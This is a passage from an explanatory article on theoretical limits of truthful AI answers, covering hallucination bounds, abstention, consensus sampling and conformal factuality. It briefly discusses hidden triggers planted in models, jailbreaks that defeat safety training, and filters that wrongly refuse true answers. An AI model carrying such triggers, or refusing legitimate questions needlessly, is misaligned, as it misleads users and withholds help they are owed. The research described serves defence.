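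Even when a question has a definite answer that a program can work out, doing so can take too long. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli mention Presburger arithmetic, which consists of statements about whole numbers that use only addition and comparison. A program can decide whether any such statement is true, but the time this takes can grow as fast as 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ, where *n* is the length of the statement and *c* is a positive constant. An assistant that handled only these statements would have a narrow topic and an exact specification, but it would still get some of the longer statements wrong if it had to answer yes or no within a much shorter time limit.

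### Infinitely many failures, but a negligible probability

Suzuki and colleagues prefer to measure failure by the probability that a randomly drawn user question gets an unacceptable answer. They prove that enough training data can make this probability as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. The proof assumes that the training questions are independent draws from the same mix as users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable.

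The system in the proof memorises the training questions and their answers. It repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again and returns an empty text otherwise. The probabilities of all question lengths add up to 1, so questions beyond some length have a small total probability. The proof picks such a length and calculates how much training data the system needs in order to see nearly all the likely shorter questions.

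If the alphabet has A characters and at most a fraction ε/2 of questions are longer than *n* characters, it is enough to have more than

(2Aⁿ⁺¹/ε) × ln(Aⁿ⁺¹/ε)

training examples. The probability of a bad answer is then below ε, except in a fraction ε of possible training samples. Take 26 letters and a space, and suppose that 99.5% of questions have at most ten characters. To bring the probability of a bad answer below 1%, this formula asks for about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ examples, and ten characters are too few even for the words "opening hours".

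Suzuki and colleagues also prove that any training method that must work for every possible truth needs such enormous amounts of data. They don't think real language models need so much, because language has regularities that a model can learn. They use their memorising system to show that a system can fail on infinitely many questions, as in the diagonal argument, and still almost never fail in use.

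Suppose users ask Question 1 half the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others fails on infinitely many questions, but the probability that a user asks one of them is only 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Better training could move the first failure to Question 41 and reduce that probability to about one in a trillion, but the system would still fail on infinitely many questions.

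If developers know how quickly long questions become rare, they can calculate in advance how much data will be enough. If they don't, the probability of failure still falls towards zero as the data grow, but they can't say beforehand how much will be enough. When there are only finitely many questions, the memorising system's data will eventually include every question that has any chance of coming up, and then it never fails on them. When the truth follows one of a few known rules, a handful of examples may be enough to identify the right one.

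Bowen Xu doubts that training questions and later questions come from the same mix. He repeats Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects this to continue, until it is slaughtered. Restricting a system to a narrow topic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a library can change its opening hours after the system is trained on them.

A negligible probability of error also gives no protection against someone who chooses the question. A hostile user could defeat the memorising system in the example by typing almost any question too long to have appeared in its training data. Suzuki and colleagues say that whether such rare errors are acceptable depends on the application, and compare them with the rare messages that engineers ignore in data compression. That comparison fits cases where nobody is choosing messages to make the code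 fail.

The memorising system answers very few questions, but if an empty reply counts as declining to answer, it never states a falsehood, because all its stored answers are acceptable.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

A separate argument concerns how often models err, and it doesn't assume infinitely many questions or adversarially chosen correct answers. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that a base model that predicts text well will invent certain kinds of fact, even if everything in its training text is true.

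The argument relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear, on average, with that probability in the kind of text it learned from.

The birthdays of people who are not famous follow no pattern, so a model either saw a person's birthday in training or has to guess. Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen implies that if 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample appear exactly once, the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen. For each person whose birthday it hasn't seen, 364 of the possible statements are false and one is true, and the model cannot tell which is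 true, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". Let *s* be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Let *E* be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and let δ measure how far the model is from being calibrated. For facts with no pattern, with at least 99% probability,

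error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a billion training examples, an *s* of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person, and a δ of 1%, the three subtracted terms are about 0.5%, 0.5% and 1%, so the model gives a false date in at least 18% of its replies to questions from the same mix.

Base models tend to be calibrated because training adjusts them to give high probability to the text they see. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that if the calibration discrepancy δ is not zero, a model could improve its training score by scaling one group of its probabilities up or down. Training that can make such simple adjustments therefore tends to remove the discrepancy. Later training often has other goals, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

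Abstaining escapes the bound. A model that answered "I don't know" about every rare birthday would make no errors about them. It would also be a poor imitation of its training text, which does state those birthdays, so δ would be large and the bound would promise nothing. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates: it has a database of fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. (What a system loses by abstaining is a separate matter.)

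This bound still holds when the set of questions is finite, and Kalai and Vempala assume a finite set of possible facts. A smaller scope helps only if each fact within it appears several times in training, so that *s* falls towards zero. The bound also disappears when the truth follows a rule the model can learn, as in arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent book and article titles, since most real titles appear many times. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of those inventions.

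Models can also err because they are too simple for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that sees only the previous two words. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "his mind". The model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them and is wrong at least half the time on average. More data would not help this model, even though there are only two questions and the correct answers are obvious.

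### Learning what is false from true statements

Another group of theorems concerns what a learner can work out from true statements alone. They use a model called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A "language" here is the set of all statements that are true in some possible world. The learner has a collection of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly chooses one of them as the truth. The adversary then reveals true statements one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each statement, the learner must produce a new true statement. It succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

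Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose candidates fit in a numbered list. The result was surprising because the older task of identifying the true language is impossible for most collections. The learner can avoid errors without knowing the whole truth, but its output becomes less varied. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for most collections, a large class of models, including those that write word by word, cannot both avoid falsehoods and remain able to produce every true statement. If the learner also receives examples of false statements, some learner can do both for any countable collection.

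Detecting falsehoods is harder than avoiding them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, considered a detector that is given true statements and can check whether a system would produce any particular statement. The detector must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the system produces any falsehoods. The researchers proved this is possible for exactly those collections of languages in which a learner can identify the true one.

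In one direction, a learner that has identified the truth can check each of the system's statements against it. In the other direction, the learner treats each candidate language as if it were a system and runs the detector on it. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains a false statement, and the revealed statements rule out every candidate that is missing a true one. The first candidate that neither test rejects is the true language.

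True statements alone may not be enough to detect whether a system produces falsehoods. In a simple example, statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. A learner that produces a new statement each time makes at most one error. A detector judging a system that can produce every statement has a harder task. If it reaches a verdict of "no falsehoods" that no later true statements can change, it will be wrong if one of the statements it hasn't seen is false. If later true statements can always change its verdict, an adversary can keep the verdict changing forever, even when every statement is true.

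Detection is possible when the candidates have a helpful structure. Let each candidate consist of all the multiples of some number. The greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far eventually equals that number, so a learner can identify the truth, and detection follows. (Karbasi and colleagues give this collection as an example in which detection is impossible, but that is a slip, since their own theorem implies the opposite.)

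Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector eventually receives every statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector reports "no falsehoods" until it reaches a false statement that the system would produce, which it eventually does if one exists. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback.

The result is weak as a guarantee, however. The detector simply tests statements forever, using a perfect judge of truth. If the system is truthful, the verdict is right from the start, but no one can ever know that a false statement won't turn up later. If the set of statements is finite, the detector eventually checks them all, and its verdict is then final. A complete list of the true statements would work equally well, since any statement missing from it must be false. A library's calendar of opening hours is close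 to such a list.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied learners that may make errors forever, but only at a limited rate. For example, a learner that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million steps, and its error rate approaches zero. They proved that for some collections, a learner can achieve a long-run error rate of zero, but no learner can stop making errors altogether. For every rate above zero, such as 10% or 50%, there is a collection in which a learner can achieve that rate but nothing lower. In the worst collection, an adversary can prevent a given learner from ever producing a correct statement.

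All these collections are uncountable, meaning their candidates can't be put in a numbered list. If the truth belongs to a countable collection, a learner makes only finitely many errors, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result. Restricting the possible truths can therefore reduce endless errors to a finite number. But worst-case truthfulness requires zero errors, and a learner in this model may make any number of them before it has seen enough.

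## Systems that may decline to answer

A system that declines every question never states a falsehood, so worst-case truthfulness is easy to achieve if usefulness doesn't matter. Answering many questions without ever stating a falsehood is difficult.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, defines soundness and coverage for systems that reply Yes, No or Abstain to yes-or-no questions. A system is sound if every Yes and every No is correct. It covers a set of questions if it replies Yes or No to every question in the set. For example, a library's assistant that correctly says whether the library opens on each weekday, and abstains about the weekend, is sound and covers the weekdays. If it got Wednesday wrong, it would no longer be sound, but it would still cover the weekdays.

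These definitions never count an abstention as an error, so its wording matters. Only a plain refusal makes no claim. The possible wordings Imamura lists include "I do not know", which is false if the system does know, and "undetermined", which is false if the question has a settled answer.

### Questions that the axioms settle

A system that must always reply yes or no will get some mathematical questions wrong, as the halting problem shows. No program that is allowed to abstain can answer every question that has a proof or a disproof and decline all the others.

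Under the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, a sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms and refutable if its negation does. If the axioms are consistent, no sentence is both, and Kurt Gödel's work implies that some sentences are neither. Suppose a system always finishes, and replies Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one. It may do anything with the remaining sentences.

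1. Collect all the sentences to which the system replies Yes. The collection contains every provable sentence and no refutable one.
2. A program can tell whether any sentence belongs to the collection, because it only has to run the system and read the reply.
3. But no program can recognise a collection that contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. Logicians call the two sets computably inseparable.
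4. Therefore, no such system exists.

Imamura takes the third step from a 1958 paper by Raymond Smullyan and says that the note applies classical theorems without proving new ones.

A short argument shows why the third step is true. One can write a program P that contains a copy of the system and runs it on the question of whether the sentence "P prints 1" is true. Standard techniques let a program refer to its own text, and let logicians translate statements about programs into statements about whole numbers. P prints 0 if the system replies Yes, and prints 1 if the system replies No or abstains. P always finishes, and the axioms are strong enough to prove what any finished program printed. So if the system replies Yes, the sentence is refutable, and the system should have replied No. If the system replies No or abstains, the sentence is provable, and the system should have replied Yes.

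A sound system has to abstain on this sentence, because either definite answer would be wrong. When it abstains, P prints 1, and anyone who runs P can see that the sentence is true. The developers could add that answer by hand, but to stay sound, the enlarged system would have to abstain on another sentence of the same kind. They can keep extending a sound system's coverage, but it will never answer every settled question.

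The requirement that the system always finishes is essential. Imamura notes that a program could list all provable and all refutable sentences side by side until the one in question appeared. It would answer every settled question correctly but run forever on the others, and a user couldn't tell a long search from an endless one. A practical version would stop after an hour and abstain. It would be sound if the axioms are true, and a longer limit would let it answer more questions, but no time limit computable in advance is long enough for every settled question. For some more complex pairs of sets, even programs that may run forever fail.

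### Arithmetic without multiplication

The obstacle does not arise in Presburger arithmetic, which has no multiplication. A procedure can decide all its sentences by removing phrases of the form "there is a number". For example, "there is a number x such that x + x = y" becomes "y is even". This leaves only simple statements about particular numbers, which a program can check.

Removing multiplication therefore allows a system to be sound and cover every question, whereas no system can be sound and cover all the settled questions when multiplication is included. Yet both sets of questions are infinite, and most people would say they have the same topic. For example, "every whole number is even or is one more than an even number" needs only addition, while "there are infinitely many prime numbers" needs multiplication.

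Multiplication is not always an obstacle. Imamura also mentions Alfred Tarski's procedure, which decides every sentence about adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers, including fractions and numbers such as √2. The real numbers are easier than the whole numbers in this respect, though they might seem a larger subject. Anyone restricting a system's scope therefore has to consider what its questions can express, as well as what they are about.

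These procedures can be too slow for a system with a deadline, which would then have to abstain. Imamura says that the existence of a procedure doesn't guarantee that a deployed language model will answer correctly. Developers have to run the procedure to benefit from it, rather than let the model guess its result.

### Answering only when all hypotheses agree

Most subjects have no axioms, so a system has to learn from examples. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that must recognise when the examples determine the answer to a question. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. An adversary chooses the true hypothesis and then all the questions. The learner may say "I don't know" and then see the right answer, but a single wrong answer makes the run a failure. The aim is to limit how many times the learner says "I don't know".

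The simplest method keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, and answers only if they all give the same answer. Suppose a car park is free for stays up to a limit, and the assistant has been told only that the limit is one, two, three or four hours. Drivers ask the assistant whether a particular stay is free.

| Hypothesis | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
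| Limit is 1 hour | Free | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| Limit is 2 hours | Free | Free | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| Limit is 3 hours | Free | Free | Free | Not free | Not free |
| Limit is 4 hours | Free | Free | Free | Free | Not free |
| Assistant's first reply | Free | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know | Not free |

The assistant can answer questions about stays of one hour and five hours before it has seen any examples. If a driver asks about three hours, it abstains and then learns that three hours is not free. That rules out limits of three and four hours, so it can now also answer about four hours, even though nobody has asked about a stay of that length. Only two hours is still uncertain.

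The questions could arrive in a worse order. Suppose the limit is four hours, and drivers ask about two hours, then three, then four. The assistant abstains each time, and each correct answer rules out only one hypothesis, so only the true limit is left after three abstentions. In general, every abstention removes at least one hypothesis, because the assistant abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and then at least one of them is wrong. The number of abstentions is therefore at most one fewer than the number of hypotheses. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses a set of four thresholds like these limits, and shows that an adversary can force all three abstentions on any learner that never errs.

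The bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of questions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has 20 regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. There are about a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker. The learner abstains at most 379 times, and then answers correctly about every group.

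Even infinitely many hypotheses can be manageable if they have a helpful structure. Suppose that a café sells coffee, tea and cake at unknown prices. One bill shows that one of each costs £9 in total, and another shows that a coffee costs £3. The assistant can work out that a tea and a cake together cost £6, even though infinitely many pairs of prices would fit. It can also tell that the bills don't determine the price of a tea, so it can decline to give one. An ordinary learner might settle on £3 for every item, which fits both bills, and never notice that a tea actually costs £2. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives a limit of *n* abstentions for problems of this kind with *n* items. In other problems, storing all the remaining hypotheses can take an impractical amount of memory.

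*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applied the same idea to language. Its system translates questions into a logical language that a database can process, and assumes that each word always contributes the same symbols to the translation. Given translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can derive "area of Ohio" by adding the symbols for "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa" and subtracting those for "cities in Iowa".

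Infinitely many dictionaries may fit the examples, but the system only needs to compare two, which it picks in a suitably random way during training. If any fitting dictionaries disagree about a new question, these two will too, with probability 1. This is because the dictionaries that agree with the first one about that question form such a thin slice of the whole set that a random choice has zero probability of landing in it. When fitting dictionaries disagree about a question, any definite reply would be wrong under at least one of them, so the examples alone can't justify answering.

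Unlike estimates from a clean test run, this guarantee does not require test questions to resemble the training questions. A version of the method tolerates a limited number of errors that an adversary has put into the training translations, although it then has to abstain more often. The guarantee covers only the translation, so an answer about the area of Ohio could still be wrong if the database contains a false figure.

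Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions. All its definite answers were correct. It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the questions and the full logical translation for 59%. The assumption about words doesn't hold exactly in GeoQuery, so the proof doesn't guarantee that definite answers there will be correct. Still, the test shows that a system restricted to a narrow subject can give many useful answers under a very strict rule.

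### Narrow subjects that are hard to learn

Even a narrow subject can require an enormous number of abstentions. Suppose that a safe has 20 switches, each up or down, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 settings opens it. An assistant answers only whether a given setting opens the safe. Each setting that fails rules out only itself, so until the assistant learns the right setting, it can't say No about any setting it hasn't seen. In the worst case, it has to abstain 1,048,575 times. With *n* switches, the number is 2ⁿ − 1.

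This example is adapted from *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010). They point out that a learner that says No until it is wrong makes only one mistake, because that mistake reveals the answer. A learner that is not allowed any mistakes must therefore abstain about a million times to avoid a single error.

The difficulty with the safe also affects rules that combine several conditions. Suppose a grant requires applicants to meet every condition on an unknown list, drawn from *n* possible conditions. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "not eligible" when it is unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. If the learner is never allowed to be wrong, the number of times it must abstain can grow like 2^(*n*/2).

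Allowing the learner a few mistakes lowers the limit on abstentions for any finite list of hypotheses. With about a million hypotheses, Sayedi and colleagues reduce the limit from about a million abstentions to about 1,450 if the learner may make one mistake, and to about 300 if it may make two. In a simple version for one mistake, the learner follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses if fewer than about 1,000 disagree, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention then removes at least about 1,000 hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than about 1,000. This guarantee is strong, but it isn't worst-case truthfulness, because a user can't know which answer will be the mistake.

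Developers can do better on some subjects by choosing the examples themselves before release. If the car park had a million possible limits, they could find the right one in twenty lookups by checking the middle one, discarding half the hypotheses, and repeating. This doesn't work for the safe, where almost every lookup rules out only one setting, whichever one the developers choose. It also doesn't work for facts with no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, because an example about one person rules out nothing about another. A narrow subject makes it much easier for a system to be both sound and useful if a few examples settle many questions. Otherwise, the system can do little more than repeat what people have told it.

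The limit on abstentions also holds only if the system is told the right answer after each one. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies the common case in which it isn't told. For example, a voice assistant that says it did not understand a question may never find out the right reply. The method that answers only when all hypotheses agree would still make no mistakes, but it wouldn't learn from its abstentions and could refuse the same question forever.

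### When the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true. If the car park is actually free for up to six hours, the assistant will tell the first driver who asks that a five-hour stay is not free, because all four hypotheses agree on that wrong answer. The assistant may eventually learn something that contradicts every hypothesis. Li and colleagues note that their method detects this, but the assistant may have given many false answers by then.

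Zhang and Chaudhuri show that allowing for a few exceptions to the hypotheses can make an assistant that must never be wrong abstain far more often. Suppose that a library opens every day, except perhaps one unidentified day. The only main hypothesis, that the library is always open, is wrong about at most one date. But the assistant has to abstain about every date it hasn't checked, because any of them could be the exception. If visitors keep asking about new dates, it may have to abstain forever. An assistant that may make one mistake can answer "open" every time until it comes across the exception.

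More generally, if the truth may differ from the hypotheses on up to *l* questions, there is a case in which no learner can both make fewer than *l* mistakes and limit its abstentions. The library can avoid this limit by publishing a complete list of closures. A guarantee then depends on the list being correct, but it is easier for the library to ensure that than for a learner to discover the closures.

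### Agreement between several models

Nobody can list the hypotheses that fit a large language model's training text, let alone show that one of them is true of the world. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare a handful of models instead. Some of these models are safe, meaning that they rarely give unsafe answers to the prompt in question. The others may behave in any way at all, and may even be hostile. The procedure doesn't know which models are safe. It takes three numbers: the number of models *k*, the number *s* that it assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. Each round works as follows:

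1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Find the probability with which each of the *k* models would have written that answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* smallest probabilities by the average of all *k*. Release the answer with a probability equal to the result.

If the procedure has released nothing after *R* rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models answer a question about a medicine dose, and only two answers are possible. Models A and B each give the right answer with probability 0.999, and Model C always gives the wrong one. The developers set *s* to 2. For the right answer, the two smallest probabilities are 0 and 0.999, so their average is 0.4995. The average of all three is 0.666, so the procedure releases the right answer 75% of the time when a model proposes it. For the wrong answer, the two smallest probabilities are both 0.001 and the average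 of all three is 0.334, so the procedure releases it about 0.3% of the time when a model proposes it. Over five rounds, the procedure gives the wrong answer about 0.2% of the time and abstains about 3% of the time. Picking a model at random and trusting it would give the wrong answer about a third of the time.

The procedure guarantees that the probability of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models. In the example, that is 5 × 0.001, or 0.5%. In each round, the chance that a model proposes an answer and the procedure releases it equals the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models give that answer. This can't be more than the average of the probabilities from the *s* safest models, whichever models they are. Over *R* rounds, the total chance is at most *R* times as large.

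The guarantee covers each prompt separately, including one chosen by an adversary. It applies to any definition of "unsafe", including "false", even if nobody could list all the false answers. This makes the procedure useful against the hidden triggers described earlier, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than *k* − *s* of the models to make the system give a false answer.

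The bound is only useful if at least *s* models are reliable on the prompt. If Model B in the example is also always wrong, the procedure gives the wrong answer about 97% of the time and never gives the right one. Developers can reduce the danger of hostile models by choosing models from different companies, but if all the models learned the same popular misconception, they will agree on it. Kalai and colleagues say that the procedure fails if every model gives unsafe answers. They also expect it to be less useful against "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models.

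The limit on abstentions requires a majority of the models to be safe, although the safety bound does not. The safe models must also overlap, meaning they give the same answers similar probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 12% after 20 rounds and 0.5% after 50. Each extra round also raises the limit on unsafe answers, so developers have to choose between more refusals and more risk.

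The method would nearly always abstain when asked for long answers, because two good models may agree on every fact and still have almost no chance of writing the same paragraph. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap between models when the form of the answer is tightly restricted, as with yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and identifying facts. Restricting the range of possible answers can therefore be as useful as restricting the topic.

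An experiment with images tested the procedure in nearly ideal conditions. Two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third generated pictures with a made-up credit card number hidden in them. Over 30 prompts, the procedure never released a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and separately trained models would do worse.

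*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) responds to the frequent abstentions by proposing a version that always answers. If every round fails, it chooses one of the rejected answers. The limit on unsafe answers then rises by the probability that every round fails, multiplied by the probability that the final choice is unsafe. In the medicine example, the limit could rise from 0.5% to about 3.6%. This increase is small only if the models overlap well, and in that case the original procedure would rarely have abstained.

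### The cost of refusing, and of refusing wrongly

Refusing to answer has drawbacks even when it is the right decision. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders more tests instead of making a diagnosis, which takes time and money. In their model, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a smaller penalty, *c*. The system should therefore answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below *c*, and abstaining at the slightest doubt makes sense only if *c* is zero. If *c* is 0.1, the system should answer when it is more than 90% sure.

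Declining to answer may be reasonable when a parent asks about a dose of medicine and can easily telephone a pharmacist. It is less reasonable if the parent will guess the dose or ask a less careful chatbot, because the system then avoids giving a false answer without preventing a dosing error.

Refusing the right questions is also difficult. Evans and colleagues compare a system that stops making claims in unfamiliar conversations to a person who admits ignorance outside their field. But people often misjudge where their expertise ends, and a system can make the same mistake. Suppose a model would answer 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly and 100 incorrectly, and a second program filters its answers, catching 95 of the false ones and wrongly blocking 2% of the true ones. Users then receive five false answers and lose 198 true ones. A stricter setting might catch 99 of the false answers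 but block 10% of the true ones. Users would then lose 990 true answers, and the system still wouldn't be sound because one false answer would get through.

If the second program is itself a learned model, it must handle the same vast space of conversations as the first. To guarantee that the whole system is sound, developers would have to show that the second program catches every false answer, which may be no easier than showing that the first model never gives one. The task is easier if the decision to refuse follows a simple, exact rule. The car-park assistant only has to check whether the remaining hypotheses give the same answer, and an engineer could prove that it does this correctly. However, the proof would not detect that the six-hour limit was missing from the list.

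## Guarantees about the average question

Unlike the learners that never err, the statistical methods known as conformal prediction don't need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. They work with any model, even one whose workings are secret, and guarantee that at least a chosen share of answers will be right. This guarantee is weaker than soundness because the share is an average over questions.

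*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to free text written by language models. Its method, conformal factuality, deletes the doubtful parts of an answer so that the rest is wholly correct with probability at least 1 − α, where the developer chooses α. If α is 0.2, at least 80% of the edited answers should contain no false claims.

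### Choosing what to delete

Suppose a museum uses the method on an assistant that describes its collection:

1. The museum gathers some typical questions with the assistant's answers, and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A program gives every claim a score for how likely it seems to be true.
3. A person labels every claim true or false. For each answer, the museum notes the highest score that a false claim received, or zero if there were no false claims. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
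4. The museum uses these numbers to set a single threshold.
5. From then on, a program splits and scores each new answer, deletes the claims at or below the threshold, and joins the rest into a readable text.

Suppose the museum labels nine answers, and the highest false scores are 12, 25, 31, 40, 48, 55, 63, 71 and 90. With *n* labelled answers, the threshold is the *k*th lowest of these scores, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For an 80% promise, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 71. For a 90% promise, *k* is 9 and the threshold is 90. The table applies both thresholds to a new answer about a painting.

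| Claim | Score | 80% promise | 90% promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an oil painting | 96 | Kept | Kept |
| The artist painted it in Venice | 84 | Kept | Deleted |
| A merchant commissioned it | 74 | Kept | Deleted |
| It hung in a chapel until 1790 | 58 | Deleted | Deleted |

The new answer also has a highest false score, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this score is equally likely to hold any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. In eight of those places it is no higher than 71, so the threshold removes every false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that, in general, the probability of a wholly correct answer is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

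For a 95% promise, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine numbers, so the museum would have to delete everything. To keep any text, it needs at least 19 labelled answers for a 95% promise, and at least 999,999 for a promise of no more than one failure in a million. As with the 3/n rule for clean tests, no finite number of examples is enough to promise zero failures.

The proof works for any scores, even random ones, but poor scores make the method delete many more true claims. To score a claim, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported it. They labelled 50 GPT-4 answers in each of three tests. About a quarter of the short biographies were wholly correct before filtering. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On real search questions, correctness rose by about 15 percentage points and a quarter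 of the claims were removed. On mathematics problems, correctness rose by a similar amount and a tenth of the claims were removed.

A higher guarantee can leave very little of an answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that a 90% guarantee on medical questions kept only 24% of claims on average with this kind of scoring, and 39% with better scores. In one example, a 90% guarantee removed almost all of an answer about the shingles vaccine, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. They therefore suggest keeping most of each answer and attaching a probability to it, which in their tests ranged from about 50% to 85%. These probabilities are also guaranteed, so between 70% and 80% of the answers labelled 70% to 80%, for instance, should be wholly correct.

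Deleting claims one by one can also spoil an argument. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) show a solution to a mathematics problem in which the original method deletes a step that the next step relies on. Their version records which steps depend on which, and keeps a step only if the steps that support it are also kept. With a 90% guarantee, it kept at least 80% of the claims in their mathematics tests.

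### Questions from the same source

The proof assumes that the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Questions drawn at random from one pool of visitors satisfy this. If the museum labels answers to adults' questions in winter and uses the threshold for school parties in summer, the new number may not be equally likely to take each of the ten places.

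Even with exchangeable questions, the 80% is an average over all the sets of examples that the museum might have labelled. The museum has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. Its threshold protects less than 65% of future answers if at least eight of the nine labelled answers have numbers among the lowest 65%. The probability of this is 9 × 0.65⁸ × 0.35 + 0.65⁹, or about 12%. Labelling more answers makes this less likely. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples into 25 for setting the threshold and 25 for testing it, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

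### An average can hide a bad topic

Suppose that 800 of the museum's next 1,000 questions are about paintings and 200 are about coins. After filtering, all 800 answers about paintings are wholly correct, but only 100 of the 200 about coins are. The overall rate is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the promised 90%, but half the answers a coin collector gets contain a false claim.

Real systems show the same pattern. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for a small model's texts about inventions and landmarks. The texts met the target overall, but those about landmarks fell short and those about inventions exceeded it. Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were correct much less often when their subjects were likely to be rare in the model's training text.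 Readers are probably also less likely to notice errors about obscure people, because claims about them are harder to check.

The museum could set separate thresholds for paintings and coins. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind within each named group, however few examples there are. But each group needs its own labelled answers, at least 19 for a useful 95% guarantee. Someone also has to think of each group first, so the coin threshold could still hide a problem with Roman coins.

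Continuing to divide the groups until each contains a single question doesn't work. Cherian and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions, and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) adds that attempting one generally makes the output uninformative. If a question has no labelled answer, labels on answers to other questions show whether the threshold is safe for it only if the questions are known to be alike in some way. Otherwise, the only safe choice is to delete everything. Rubashevskii and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate a suitable threshold from the question's wording. This brought both topics closer to the target, but the proven guarantee still holds only on average.

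A hidden weakness on one topic also makes the overall rate depend on what people ask. If a coin exhibition opens and half of the questions are about coins, the museum's overall rate falls from 90% to 75%, even though the assistant is no worse at either subject. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address this by training a second program to estimate which topic a new question belongs to, then giving more weight to labelled examples from that topic. They prove that the guarantee holds for any mix of known topics if the second program's estimates are good enough, but it would not hold if a new topic appeared.

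### When the examples no longer match

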